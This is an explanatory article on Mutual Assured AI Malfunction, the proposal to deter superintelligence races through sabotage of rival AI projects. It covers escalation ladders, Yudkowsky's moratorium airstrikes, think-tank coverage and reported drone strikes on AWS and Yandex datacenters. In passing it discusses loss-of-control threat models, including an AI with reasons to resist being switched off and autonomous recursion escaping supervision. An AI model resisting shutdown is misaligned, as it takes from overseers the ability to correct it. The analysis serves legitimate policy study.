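# Sabotage and military strikes on rival AI datacenters as a deterrent in the race to superintelligence

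## What is a maiming attack, and why would a state threaten one?

Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is a proposed form of deterrence between states competing to build very advanced artificial intelligence. Any state that tried to dominate the others through AI could expect its rivals to sabotage the attempt, and proponents believe this would deter states from trying. *Superintelligence Strategy* set out the idea in March 2025. Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, wrote the paper with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of the AI data company Scale AI.

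A maiming attack is any attack on a rival's AI project. It can be hidden tampering with software, an open cyberattack, damage to the power plant that feeds a datacenter, or a kinetic attack, meaning physical destruction by missiles, bombs or drones. Hendrycks and his co-authors put kinetic attacks near the top of an escalation ladder, a list of increasingly severe measures, and hope that milder steps would make them unnecessary.

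### Training runs, datacenters and superintelligence

Developers train modern AI models rather than programming their abilities by hand. They start with a network whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers, the model weights. Software feeds the network an example, measures the error in its output, adjusts the weights slightly, and repeats this over trillions of words of text and then over practice problems that it can score. A frontier training run is at the limit of what current hardware and budgets allow. Developers keep enlarging these runs because more data and computing power have steadily improved performance for at least a decade, as Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) recount in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*.

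Such a training run uses tens of thousands of specialised chips or more for weeks or months. The chips all work on the same weights and must constantly exchange results, so builders pack them close together. Together they need as much electricity as a city, and enough cooling to remove the heat. The most advanced AI work is therefore concentrated in a small number of very large, highly visible buildings. When the run ends, the owner has a file of weights, which they can copy and store elsewhere.

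Superintelligence means AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, while artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that matches humans across a wide range of tasks. In an interview that Frazier, Hendrycks and Patja (2025) released as *Dan Hendrycks on National Security in the Age of Superintelligent AI*, Hendrycks warned against treating either as all or nothing. Abilities arrive unevenly, and only some of them would give a superpower a reason for sabotage. AI that could find nuclear submarines at sea would be one such reason, because it would threaten one government to the benefit of another. AI that helps a terrorist make a biological weapon worries every government, so it gives them a reason to cooperate.

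The route that most concerns MAIM's proponents is an intelligence recursion, meaning fully autonomous AI research in which AIs design the next generation of AIs. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) distinguishes this from current practice, where AI assists human researchers. Hendrycks gave Frazier the example of a company with about 200 researchers that builds an AI capable of world-class AI research, then runs 100,000 copies of it, each at 100 times human speed. Taken literally, that multiplies the company's research labour by 50,000. Progress would not speed up by the same factor, since experiments would still need chips and time, but even a small fraction of that speedup could turn a lead of months into one that no rival could close. Rendall and colleagues think the early stages of such a loop are arguably visible already, given how much AI engineering now depends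 on AI coding agents.

### Deterrence, and the words for attacking first

*Refining MAIM* (2025), by David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), defines deterrence as making an action less attractive by attaching unwelcome consequences to it. A red line is an activity that would trigger a response. Strategists distinguish two kinds of deterrence. Deterrence by denial makes the act likely to fail. For example, a government has little reason to send an invasion fleet that it expects to be sunk on the way. Deterrence by punishment leaves the act feasible but threatens harm in return, such as the bombing of the invader's cities.

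A pre-emptive attack targets a threat that the attacker believes is imminent, while a preventive attack targets one that may grow later. The usual example of pre-emption is Israel's strike on Egyptian airfields in June 1967, when Egyptian forces were massed near the border. A common example of preventive war is the American invasion of Iraq in 2003. Writers on MAIM use the words loosely. *Superintelligence Strategy* uses the term "preventive sabotage", while Hendrycks and Khoja write of preemption and call the danger imminent. An attack on a project still years from superintelligence is strictly preventive. An attack on a recursion already under way comes closer to pre-emption, though the attacker would still be acting on a forecast of what the recursion will produce.

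Nuclear mutual assured destruction (MAD) is the standard case of deterrence by punishment. Each side keeps enough weapons out of reach, for instance on submarines, to destroy an attacker even after a first strike. Strategists call this ability a secure second strike. In *The AI panic needs some nuclear metaphors*, Kluth recalls that the physicist Robert Oppenheimer compared the two sides in 1953 to two scorpions in a bottle, each able to kill the other only by risking its own life.

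### The argument for MAIM

Hendrycks and Khoja expect that a state that built superintelligence and kept control of it would develop weapons advanced enough to dominate all its rivals, including nuclear powers. They describe this as a fear of "superweapons", but the pace of development matters more to them than any particular weapon. A state with vastly better AI could invent and field each new weapon before others had answered the last one. Nuclear arsenals might not protect its rivals, because a missile defence good enough to stop a retaliatory strike, or a way of tracking every submarine, would remove the second-strike capability that MAD depends on. The state would then have a strategic monopoly, a lead so large that it could dictate to all others.

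A promise to use superintelligence only for peaceful ends would do little to reassure rivals. Hendrycks and Khoja give the example of Russia, which they say would take no comfort from such a promise by the United States. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Oscar Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, argues that a state finds it hard to bind itself in advance when the usual international pressures would no longer work on it afterwards. He adds that the size of the gap in AI capabilities is what would disempower a rival, so China would have little to fear from an American superintelligence if Chinese AI always remained nearly as good.

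Whether a superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power is disputed. The political scientist James Fearon, whom Rendall and colleagues cite, believes countermeasures could thwart such attempts. But the fear of being disarmed may be enough to make a government act. Even *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026), which favours making the AI industry resilient, attributes the race to the expectation that the first mover will gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage.

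If the state loses control of the superintelligence it has built, everyone is in danger, including its allies and its own population. Developers may fail to give an AI the goals they intend, and may not notice the failure, a difficulty that researchers call the alignment problem. Rendall and colleagues stress that even a superintelligence that is not hostile could harm people as a by-product of pursuing some other goal, for example by using up resources they need, and that almost any goal gives an AI a reason to resist being switched off. Hendrycks and Khoja think the risk is greatest during a recursion, when AIs would have wide licence to design their successors and people would supervise very little of the work. In a 2023 survey that Rendall and colleagues report, forty percent of the AI researchers surveyed put the chance of power-seeking AI by 2043 at one half or more.

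The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #49* (2025) argues that a state that builds a superintelligence alone will either keep control of it and be able to undermine its rivals' security, or lose control and endanger every state. A rival government therefore does not need a view on whether anyone can control a superintelligence to conclude that no other state should build one alone.

The argument also assumes that AI projects are easy to disrupt, since rivals could not otherwise act on their fear. Hendrycks and Khoja point to hardware worth billions of dollars, in datacenters so large and hot that their owners cannot easily put them underground. They also cite lax security at most AI companies and a supply chain for advanced chips that a powerful state could block for months or years. A company or government could fix some of this, but the work would take time and money away from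 the race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) that if projects became very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, the threat would depend on missiles alone, a situation they consider dangerously unstable.

The authors infer that states will act because they have both the motive and the means. Hendrycks and Khoja note that intelligence services and cyber commands already spy on rivals' technology and prepare to disrupt it, even when far less is at stake. Most discussions cast China as the saboteur because American companies lead. In TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI* (2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang instead ask American readers how Washington might reasonably respond if Beijing had taken the lead and was about to reach self-improving AI.

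Sabotage becomes a deterrent when a would-be monopolist foresees it. Leaders who expect rivals to wreck their project before it succeeds have less reason to start it, or at least to start it alone. They might also decide to fight back. Delaney makes that possibility explicit in his version of the argument, which has three claims: China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence; it will therefore carry out maiming attacks; and the United States will then back down rather than risk a world war. He assigns the two countries these roles for simplicity, and adds that Russia may have more reason than China to attack, since it cannot otherwise compete in AI.

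### How MAIM differs from mutual assured destruction

Hendrycks told Frazier that he chose the acronym largely to allude to MAD, but that the two differ in many ways. The basic difference is that under MAD a state responds after it has been attacked, whereas under MAIM it attacks a project that has not yet harmed anyone, to prevent its completion. MAIM therefore works mainly by denial, because the racing state loses its project and does not get superintelligence. There is also an element of punishment, since sabotage carries a threat of further military escalation, but the scheme does not rely on devastating the racing state. Critics have asked whether the prospect of losing a project is enough to deter a state whose alternative is to give the project up.

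Nuclear deterrence requires a state to be able to retaliate after an attack and to know who attacked it. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that MAIM requires neither. A rival would sabotage a project whenever it judged the project an imminent threat, and a developer who expects this may hold back without knowing which country would be responsible. Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to the American effort to stop Iran's nuclear programme, and they accept that MAIM might have to last only some years, until states could move to an arrangement they can verify.

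Unlike MAD, MAIM requires that each state be able to see how far its rivals have got and that each project stay open to attack. This is why the MAIM proposal advises states against hardening their datacenters (burying, dispersing or better defending them) where a rival could read it as preparation for a bid for dominance. Michael Mazarr, a political scientist at RAND, objects in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that MAIM "inverts" the logic of the Cold War. Peace then rested on the knowledge that a first strike was futile, whereas MAIM makes the first strike an institution. He has a point about the mechanism. The nuclear record is evidence that fear of retaliation can restrain governments, but it tells us much less about a standing threat to attack first.

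Nuclear deterrence also has an unusually clear red line. As Wildeford and Delaney observe in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* (2025), everyone would know that a nuclear attack had occurred. AI progress, by contrast, is gradual and mostly out of sight. Hendrycks and Khoja propose the intelligence recursion as a red line and argue that deterrence can work with some ambiguity about where the line falls.

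### A forecast and a recommendation

Delaney separates two claims in *Superintelligence Strategy* that readers have often treated as one. Descriptive MAIM is the claim that threats and acts of sabotage will keep any state from developing superintelligence alone, whether or not anybody adopts MAIM as a policy. Normative MAIM is the claim that the safest likely path is for the United States and China to advance slowly together, each under threat of sabotage by the other, and that people should try to make this standoff more stable.

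Delaney puts numbers on the descriptive claim. He gives about 70% to China's expecting disempowerment, about 60% to its then carrying out maiming attacks that delay American AI by at least six months, and about 60% to the United States' then backing down. Each figure assumes that the earlier steps have happened, so the chance of the whole chain is their product:

0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 ≈ 0.25

These estimates are one analyst's judgements, not based on data, and the result is sensitive to them. If each step were 80% likely, the conclusion would be 51% likely. The exercise is still useful because it shows that someone can think each step is more likely than not and still think the conclusion is unlikely.

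"Superintelligence Strategy" presents MAIM as a condition that the great powers are already approaching, but in the same month Hendrycks told Frazier that he was describing where the world "might be at later" and not claiming that Chinese officials thought this way. He expected them to start once more decision-makers accepted that AI could become extremely powerful within the decade. In a later essay, Mazarr finds that neither government seems to be thinking in these terms yet. Rendall and colleagues, writing in October 2026, still expect policymakers without concrete evidence of superintelligence to dismiss it as science fiction. The descriptive claim is best read as a forecast that leaders will consider sabotage if they come to believe a rival is close to superintelligence.

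A reader can accept that forecast and reject the recommendation. Someone who expects China to attack American datacenters might conclude that the United States should protect them and promise severe retaliation, which is the opposite of what MAIM's proponents advise. Delaney reduces the choice to three outcomes. MAIM could end in nuclear war, or in a negotiated slowdown that would give researchers more time to solve the alignment problem and leave a future that the United States and China share. Or China might never attack, and the United States would race to superintelligence with less time for safety and, if it kept control of it, dominate what followed. People who agree on every fact about datacenters and missiles can still disagree about which risk is worth running, because that depends on how bad a nuclear war would be, how likely researchers are to solve alignment without the extra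 time, and how much one minds sharing the future with China.

### The strategies that the authors reject

The recommendation also depends on how it compares with the alternatives, and Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang reject three. One is to leave AI developers, chips and models free of government control. They object that dangerous abilities would spread to terrorists, so their own strategy pairs deterrence with what they call nonproliferation. In the Center for AI Safety's summary, governments would track high-end chips, guard model weights like classified intelligence, and have developers build safeguards against misuse.

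States could also agree to a voluntary moratorium on dangerous development. Hendrycks and Khoja doubt that wary rivals would accept one without a reliable way to detect and stop violations. They want the threat of sabotage to enforce the halt, and they expect that threat to give states a reason to build verification systems they would otherwise put off.

The remaining alternative is a national project that seeks a monopoly. This approach has had official support in Washington. Rendall and colleagues note that in 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to race to AGI. Hendrycks told Frazier that the American lead had become too small to rely on. He also thought that nobody could keep such a project secret, since satellites would pick up a trillion-dollar datacenter in the desert and people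 would notice if several hundred leading researchers disappeared. China would then know that the United States was seeking dominance and roughly where to strike.

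## Where do strikes come in the order of measures?

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect a government to start by spying on a rival's AI project and to try harsher measures, such as bombing it, only when quieter ones fail. In *Superintelligence Strategy* they arrange these measures as an escalation ladder, a device that the American nuclear strategist Herman Kahn popularised in *On Escalation* (1965). Kahn's ladder had 44 steps, from a minor crisis to all-out nuclear war, with thresholds between groups of steps. A threshold is a line both sides recognise, so a government that crosses it should expect the other side to behave differently afterwards.

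MAIM's ladder is much shorter. How visible or reversible a step would be, and which threshold it would cross, depends on the operation, but typical cases look like this:

| Step | Aim | Visibility | Reversibility | Threshold crossed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage | Learn what a rival is building and how far it has got | None if it succeeds | Does no damage, though the rival cannot take back its secrets | None that is new, since great powers already spy on each other |
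| Covert sabotage | Slow or spoil a project without a confrontation | The owner may notice only poor results | High: developers can often return to an earlier saved version | From watching a project to interfering with it |
| Overt cyberattack | Stop the work, and let the rival know that someone stopped it | Obvious to the owner, and probably soon to the public | Moderate: days for software, months for damaged equipment | From a hidden act to an open one |
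| Kinetic attack on a datacenter or its power plant | Destroy what the project runs on | Obvious to everyone | Low: rebuilding is slow, and nobody can undo deaths | Armed force on another state's territory |
| Attacks on many datacenters | Cripple a rival's whole AI effort | Obvious to everyone | Very low | From one project to an entire industry |
| Broader hostilities, including threats to non-AI assets | Make it too costly for the rival to continue | Usually obvious | A government can withdraw a threat but not an attack | From a dispute about AI to a general conflict |

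### Short of a strike

Espionage comes first because every later step depends on knowing what the rival is doing. Satellites can show a datacenter's size and roughly how much power it uses, but not what runs inside it. Spies would want to know how capable the newest models are and how much of the research AIs do without people, since Hendrycks and Khoja propose fully autonomous research as the red line. Delaney expects China to follow American AI closely and doubts American security would be good enough to prevent it. Spying does no damage by itself. But an intruder who can read a developer's files can sometimes change them too, so a government that finds one may fear sabotage is next.

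Covert sabotage aims to make a project fail, or do worse than it should, without its owner finding out why. Insiders or hackers might interfere with training so that the finished model is mediocre. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang compare this to Stuxnet, the malware that damaged Iranian centrifuges. They add that the results of training are hard to predict even without interference, which makes sabotage easier to hide. But developers who blame a failed run on bad luck do not learn that a rival objects, so unnoticed sabotage can delay a project without deterring them. The saboteur may also be unsure whether it worked.

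An overt cyberattack stops work at a datacenter in a way the owner can recognize as deliberate, for example by shutting down its cooling or the power plant that feeds it. The attacker can still deny responsibility, but few people will take the shutdown for an accident. The attack both delays the owner and serves as a warning, and work can resume fairly soon if no equipment is broken.

This order has exceptions. A cyberattack that cut off a region's electricity in winter could kill more people than a missile that hit an empty building. Saboteurs could also start a fire that destroys equipment as surely as a bomb but looks like an accident. Still, a missile crosses a clearer line than malware, because governments have tolerated a lot of hacking from one another but have long treated an armed attack on their territory as grounds for war.

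### The strike, and the steps above it

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang imagine that some leaders would consider a kinetic attack if cyberattacks failed, on the grounds that letting one actor risk dominating or destroying the world would be worse. Hendrycks and his coauthors call such attacks "likely unnecessary" because they expect the quieter steps to be enough. They include strikes as something a desperate government might do, but do not recommend them as ordinary policy.

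A strike could target the datacenter or its power supply. Striking a power plant would leave the chips and model weights intact, so it would stop the work only until the owner found another source of electricity. It might also black out homes and hospitals, which a government could mistake for an attack on its population. A strike on the datacenter would be easier to interpret, but it would destroy far more expensive property and might kill its staff.

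A strike on a single datacenter is the last step confined to one AI project. The next steps are attacks on many datacenters, and then threats to assets unrelated to AI. At that point the states would be on their existing escalation ladders, which for nuclear powers end in nuclear war. A government might go beyond a single datacenter if the rival had copied its weights and resumed work at another site. Its leaders would therefore need to consider what they would do if the project survived before ordering the first strike. They might not get to choose the next step, because the victim could respond by threatening something else entirely.

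The state that is ahead could also be the attacker. Delaney points out that a state with a large enough lead in AI could use it to interfere with its adversaries' AI development. Better AI might make its cyberattacks more effective and let it keep a rival from catching up without a military strike. A government that finds signs of tampering in its own project could then suspect the leader as easily as a state that is behind and afraid. These two would have different reasons for attacking and might respond differently to a concession.

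### Airstrikes to enforce a moratorium

Two years before MAIM, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, proposed strikes for a different purpose. In his TIME essay *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down* (2023), he argued that a superintelligence built under anything like current conditions would most likely kill everyone on Earth. He was responding to an open letter that called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, which he thought was too little.

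Yudkowsky wanted an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large training runs. Governments would agree to cap the computing power anyone could use to train an AI, lower the cap as training methods became more efficient, and track every specialised chip sold. They would make no exceptions for themselves or their armed forces. If a country outside the agreement built a large cluster of chips anyway, the others should be willing to "destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He thought governments should fear a breach of the moratorium more than a shooting war, and that allied nuclear powers should accept some risk of a nuclear exchange to prevent large training runs.

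Under MAIM, a single government decides that a rival threatens it and attacks on its own authority. That government may keep its own advanced AI programme as long as it does not bid for dominance. Yudkowsky would instead have states enforce an agreement that also stops their own large projects. A country that refused to sign could fairly object that it never accepted the limit. He would have to answer that a superintelligence built anywhere endangers everyone, including people in countries that had no say in building it.

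The trigger for a strike also differs. Yudkowsky's is a cluster of chips, which governments could in principle detect by following chip sales and watching construction. MAIM's proposed trigger is a kind of activity inside the cluster, so two identical buildings could fall on opposite sides of the line. A limit on hardware is easier to check but much broader, because it would also prohibit some projects that were nowhere near superintelligence. Yudkowsky's essay describes no lesser measures between discovering a forbidden cluster and bombing it. "Superintelligence Strategy", the paper that proposes MAIM, accepts that states will go on developing AI and deals mostly with the steps in between.

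### The options that Stokes lists

Military strikes on Chinese datacenters became a news story in September 2026, after Jacob Stokes published *Superpowers and AGI*, a study of how AGI might change the rivalry between the United States and China. Stokes helps to run the Indo-Pacific security programme at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. His study divides the future into four phases: both states are pursuing AGI, one is close to it, only one has it, and both have it. Sabotage is most relevant in the two middle phases, when one state is ahead.

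*Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes Stokes as saying that a "laggard state" could then try to sabotage the leader's AGI, either by getting people inside or by cyberattack. Stokes thinks a cyberattack might not provoke large-scale retaliation. According to the Bulgarian news report *Съветник на Обама* (Dir.bg), he adds that states already accept cyberattacks to some extent as normal below the threshold of war.

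He calls missiles and bombs the "final option". In the passage that TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI* quotes, he describes them as the most dangerous option, with the greatest risk of escalation. He also writes that bombing would cross a threshold that the United States and China have not crossed before. TechRadar mentions Iran's missile attacks on Amazon's datacenters, but Iran was already in a conflict with the United States at the time, whereas an American strike on China in peacetime would start the fighting.

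His order is much the same as MAIM's, but espionage has an additional purpose. CNAS recommends preparing to reverse engineer or steal AGI technology if China gets it first. This would help the trailing country catch up rather than hold the leader back, as a maiming attack would. The two aims can conflict, because a government that hopes to copy a rival's system has a reason to leave that system running until it succeeds, and to avoid sabotage that might expose its spies.

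Some coverage presented this list of options as a plan. Wilkins introduces a quotation from Stokes by saying that the United States "could" try sabotage, while TechRadar introduces the same quotation with "should". Both also present him as treating AGI as inevitable, although he says explicitly that he assumes it only for the sake of the analysis and makes no judgement about whether or when it will emerge. The OECD's *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a database of AI incidents and hazards, goes further and describes the strikes as a recommendation.

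None of the nine recommendations in the CNAS executive summary calls for bombing. They include tracking the inputs to AGI and setting up diplomatic channels with China. The closest to a strike is an exercise in which officials would work through when and how Washington might step in to prevent a Chinese AGI, which is still a serious step towards planning. Stokes said at an online event that the Department of Defense and the National Security Agency should be among those examining how Washington might disrupt Chinese efforts, according to Azernews' *Former Obama-era official urges US to prepare extreme measures*. He also said that Washington should begin assessing what intelligence would justify more aggressive measures. A government that did this work would have something close to a private escalation ladder.

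In Stokes's scenario, the United States would decide on its own to strike if China were close to AGI or had reached it. As in MAIM, no international body would make the decision. But MAIM is supposed to restrain both countries through a standoff, while Stokes is advising the United States on how to compete and would leave it free to pursue AGI itself.

Stokes's trigger may also come earlier than MAIM's, since an AI that matches people may not be able to do research without them. But he argues that AGI would not automatically give a country geopolitical dominance, because the country would still have to find tasks that AGI does cheaply and well, and turn the results into wealth or military power. If he is right, a country that is behind has more time to respond than MAIM's argument assumes, and less reason to start a war on the day a rival announces AGI.

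RAND, the policy research organisation, already runs exercises that resemble the one Stokes wants. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes sessions in which a simulated National Security Advisor leads participants through an AI crisis while they work out what it means for the United States. Girven, a member of the RAND team, reports 52 runs, each using one of nine scenarios, with more than 1,400 player-hours in total. At two hours a session, that is about 13 or 14 players per run. The players include policymakers, researchers and people from industry. Such exercises can reveal which facts officials ask for first and whether they choose force sooner than expected. They are much weaker evidence of what the Chinese government would do, because the players can only guess at its reaction.

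### Making the ladder clear

A rival can be warned or reassured by an escalation ladder only if it knows about it. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang therefore want the AI powers to clarify the ladder to each other. They also want each side's readiness to maim rival AI projects to be common knowledge, meaning that both sides know about it and each knows that the other knows. A government that discovered a cyberattack on its largest AI project would then have reason to see it as a response to that project rather than the start of a general war.

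In practice, this would require governments to tell each other things they rarely discuss: what kind of AI activity they could not accept, which responses to expect before any use of missiles, and how an accused developer could show that it had stopped. If the developer had no way to show this, it would have little reason to comply with a threat, since the attack might come anyway. It would also help if officials on both sides could reach each other during a crisis to say that an operation was limited to one site.

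CNAS notes that the American and Chinese leaders discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 and told their representatives to set up a channel for further talks. Stokes wants such channels to cover AGI. Even a general conversation could be useful, because the two sides have so little shared understanding to build on. Wildeford and Delaney warn that a race for superintelligence could produce confrontations more dangerous than the Cuban Missile Crisis, partly because the rules of engagement would be far less clear.

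The lower steps are hard to clarify because they depend on secrecy. A government that described its means of covert sabotage would help the rival block them. If it said only that it had such means, the rival might think it was bluffing. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang also advise states to expand their cyber capabilities so that they need not resort to kinetic attacks. That makes sense as a way to fill in the steps below a strike, but preparations to sabotage a datacenter may look to the rival like preparations for wider sabotage, particularly if they involve the electricity grid.

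Talking about the upper steps has its own risks. When a think tank with no power to order an exercise recommended one, *Military strikes on China's data centers?*, in the Chinese newspaper Global Times, treated the recommendation as a sign of where official policy might go. A formal statement from the Pentagon would surely alarm Beijing more. It might still be worth making if each side would otherwise discover the other's limits during a crisis.

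### A hypothetical case

Suppose country A has the world's most advanced AI project and country B is six months behind. B's analysts notice that A's main developer has stopped releasing new models and has moved its senior researchers to a single guarded site. They suspect an intelligence recursion, but the developer might equally be protecting a commercial product or reacting to a leak. A datacenter running AI for customers can look much the same from outside as one running AI that is designing its successor. If B's leaders already believe A wants to dominate them, they will probably favour the more alarming explanation.

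B turns to espionage. A source inside the project reports that AIs now write almost all the code and propose most of the experiments, while people still choose which experiments to run. This is not yet a recursion by Hendrycks and Khoja's definition, because the research is not fully autonomous. But A could remove that last human step in an afternoon, and B's source might not hear about it for weeks. Stokes's four phases have the same problem, as CNAS acknowledges that they might blur together if AGI is neither discrete nor observable.

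Meanwhile, A's security staff find traces of B's spying. They cannot tell whether the intruders came to watch the project, copy its model weights or damage it, so they cut the site's outside connections and post more guards. B was looking for evidence that A was preparing a final sprint, and these precautions are consistent with one. Both governments have responded sensibly to what they could see, but their responses have given them more reason to worry about each other.

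B could warn A privately at this stage. A warning is a smaller step than any form of attack, and it gives A the chance to explain itself or let in inspectors. But it might expose B's source, and A could use the time to copy its weights to other sites. B's intelligence service would therefore have good reason to argue against a warning. If it succeeded, A would learn of B's objection only after an attack.

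Suppose B tries covert sabotage and A's next training run disappoints. B does not know whether its tampering was the cause. A's engineers suspect an ordinary fault, return to a saved version and continue, unaware of any message from B. A run might also fail for ordinary reasons before B had done anything. A, having just caught B's spies, might then blame B and retaliate, and B would see the retaliation as an unprovoked attack.

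An overt cyberattack would show A that someone had interfered, but not why. Suppose B cuts the power to A's datacenter and the outage spreads to a nearby military radar station. A's commanders must decide quickly whether B wants to stop an AI project or to blind them before an air raid. A clear escalation ladder should keep them from mistaking one for the other, but only if they have heard of the ladder and believe that B is keeping to it. And if A has already isolated the datacenter's systems, B may have no cyberattack available, which would leave it no option between covert sabotage and missiles.

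Time can remove steps as well. Imagine that B's advisers expect A's lead to become irreversible in ten weeks. They need six weeks to carry out covert sabotage and find out whether it worked, and two more for an overt cyberattack:

6 + 2 = 8 weeks

That leaves B two weeks to decide whether to strike. If B first becomes suspicious with seven weeks to go, it doesn't have time to try both of the lesser steps in turn. With one week to go, it can only strike or accept the outcome. These figures are invented, and B could save time by taking several steps at once, though A would then find it harder to recognise a limited response. The ladder works as intended only when a rival discovers the danger early, and an intelligence recursion could leave governments much less time than they are used to.

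To order a strike now, B's leaders would have to believe, on uncertain evidence, that A had started a recursion or was about to, and that further sabotage would not stop it in time. They would also need some confidence that A had not already copied the weights to a site they did not know about, and that A would not retaliate against another target. If they are wrong about the recursion, they will have bombed a nuclear power over a project that might have been years from superintelligence, but if they wait for better evidence, the strike may come too late to matter. Their best information is still the report from the source inside the project, and A cut that site's outside connections weeks ago.

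## What would a strike destroy, and could defences prevent it?

On 1 March 2026, the day after the United States and Israel began bombing Iran, Iranian drones struck two datacenters in the United Arab Emirates owned by Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing division. Another drone landed near an AWS site in Bahrain and damaged it. The Uptime Institute, which sets standards for datacenters, considers this the first confirmed military attack on one of the giant cloud companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*.

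### Amazon's sites in the Gulf

The strikes damaged the buildings and cut off their power, and water used to fight the fires caused more damage. AWS divides each of its regions into separate zones with their own power, so that the region can keep working if one zone fails. The drones disabled two of the three zones in the UAE. Amazon's computing, storage and database services there failed, which disrupted the ride-hailing company Careem, two payments firms and several of the country's main banks. Bahrain lost only one zone that day, and its region kept running until April, when damage to a second zone took it offline.

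The disruption stayed within the Gulf, unlike earlier software failures at AWS, which had brought down services around the world (Chan 2026, *Iran's revenge*). Chan also reports that Amazon was making progress with repairs in the UAE two days after the attack.

That progress did not last. More than six months after the attack, Hindustan Times' *The Gulf's AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone* reported that over 130 services were still disrupted in Abu Dhabi and 140 in Bahrain, with only five restored at each. On 15 September Amazon stopped trying to recover some of the data. Help Net Security's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* reports that Amazon could not recover anything customers had kept only in Bahrain, or only in one of the UAE zones. Most customers had already moved. Amazon is replacing the damaged equipment in the UAE and does not expect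 to have an update on Bahrain until early 2027.

Amazon's repairs are weak evidence that a bombed datacenter takes a year to rebuild. Amazon was repairing its sites during a war, within range of the country that had hit them, and it could send customers to dozens of other regions. A government that had lost its most important AI project would probably try much harder to rebuild.

Iran's Revolutionary Guard said that it chose the Bahrain site because AWS runs computing for the American military there. It did not claim to be slowing anyone's AI research. Jeremy Kahn (2026), in *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*, notes that the US military does use AWS, including to run Anthropic's AI model Claude for some intelligence work, but no outside observer has established whether the strikes interrupted any of this work. About a week later, an American-Israeli missile hit the digital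 security centre of Sepah Bank in Tehran, an attack that the Asia Society attributes to the bank's alleged ties to the Iranian military.

Some of Iran's later threats were closer to the subject of MAIM. On 3 April the Revolutionary Guard released a video threatening Stargate UAE, an AI campus under construction in Abu Dhabi that OpenAI had agreed to use. According to The Next Web (2026), Iran said it would strike if the United States carried out threatened attacks on Iranian civilian infrastructure. This was deterrence by punishment, but Iran was trying to deter American bombing, and there is no sign that it cared what OpenAI might train there.

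In July the Guard claimed to have destroyed Amazon's infrastructure in Bahrain with cruise missiles. Nobody had independently verified the claim when *Iran's IRGC claims missile strike on Amazon data infrastructure in Bahrain* (Altawell, 2026) reported it. The Guard said it was responding to American strikes on an Iranian nuclear power plant under construction, according to AzerNEWS's *Iran says it struck Amazon data center infrastructure in Bahrain*. Amazon's Bahrain region had been offline since April, so even a successful strike would have disrupted little that customers were still using.

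EnterpriseAM's *Gulf champions and Western firms are staying the course on AI infrastructure* (2026) finds that work on more than $100 billion of major AI projects in the Gulf has generally continued, despite much higher insurance costs and renewed Iranian threats in October. But OpenAI had still not signed a lease for the Abu Dhabi campus in September, according to people who spoke to the Wall Street Journal. The attacks have made some companies hesitate, but those companies can build elsewhere, such as in Texas, while a state that wants superintelligence for itself has fewer alternatives.

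The Gulf datacenters that Iran hit were commercial cloud sites, and their work was easy to split up because thousands of unrelated customers could leave one at a time with whatever they had copied. A frontier training run is a single job, so its owner would need to find a comparable cluster or rearrange the work. AI datacenters also tend to be much larger than the sites Iran hit, which makes them easier targets and more expensive to lose. The Gulf attacks are therefore good evidence that drones can close a datacenter for months, but weak evidence of how long a frontier project would take to recover.

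### Yandex's supercomputers

A closer case came on the night of 7 October 2026. Ukrainian drones started a fire at a Yandex datacenter in Sasovo, southeast of Moscow, and the site shut down completely, as Meduza's *Ukraine strikes Yandex data center housing two of the company's supercomputers* (2026) reported. Yandex runs a popular Russian search engine and develops its own AI models. Two of the three supercomputers it uses to develop them are in Sasovo.

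Drones partly disabled another Yandex site near Kaluga on 9 October. A third site, in Vladimir, shut down after an attack that weekend, according to *Ukraine strikes third Yandex data center, disrupting digital services across Russia* (Antoniuk, 2026). The remaining supercomputer is in Vladimir. The Russian outlet T-invariant claims that all three supercomputers are out of action, but Centrum.cz's *Úder dronů na ruská datová centra* found no independent confirmation, and Yandex would not say whether the attacks had affected them. The company said it could not yet tell whether it could restore the equipment at Sasovo.

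Ukraine probably did not set out to stop Russian AI. President Zelensky called the Kaluga strike a "tit-for-tat response" to Russian attacks on Ukrainian datacenters (Reuters, *Ukraine hits second major tech site, expanding range of targets inside Russia*, 2026), and Meduza noted that the drones over Sasovo may have been meant for an industrial plant next door. Even so, the attacks may have interrupted a national AI effort, which makes them useful for estimating what a deliberate maiming attack could do.

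UA.News' *Ukrainian strikes have set back the development of AI in Russia* (2026) relays T-invariant's estimate that cleaning the servers would take up to half a year, and that it would take years to replace damaged chips, which sanctions prevent Yandex from buying openly. Nobody can check this estimate without access to the machines, and a Ukrainian outlet has an interest in reporting a high figure. But the point about sanctions is plausible. Yandex's most powerful supercomputer ranked 19th in the world in 2021 and has since fallen to between 101st and 200th because the company has been unable to upgrade it.

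### What would be lost, and what would survive

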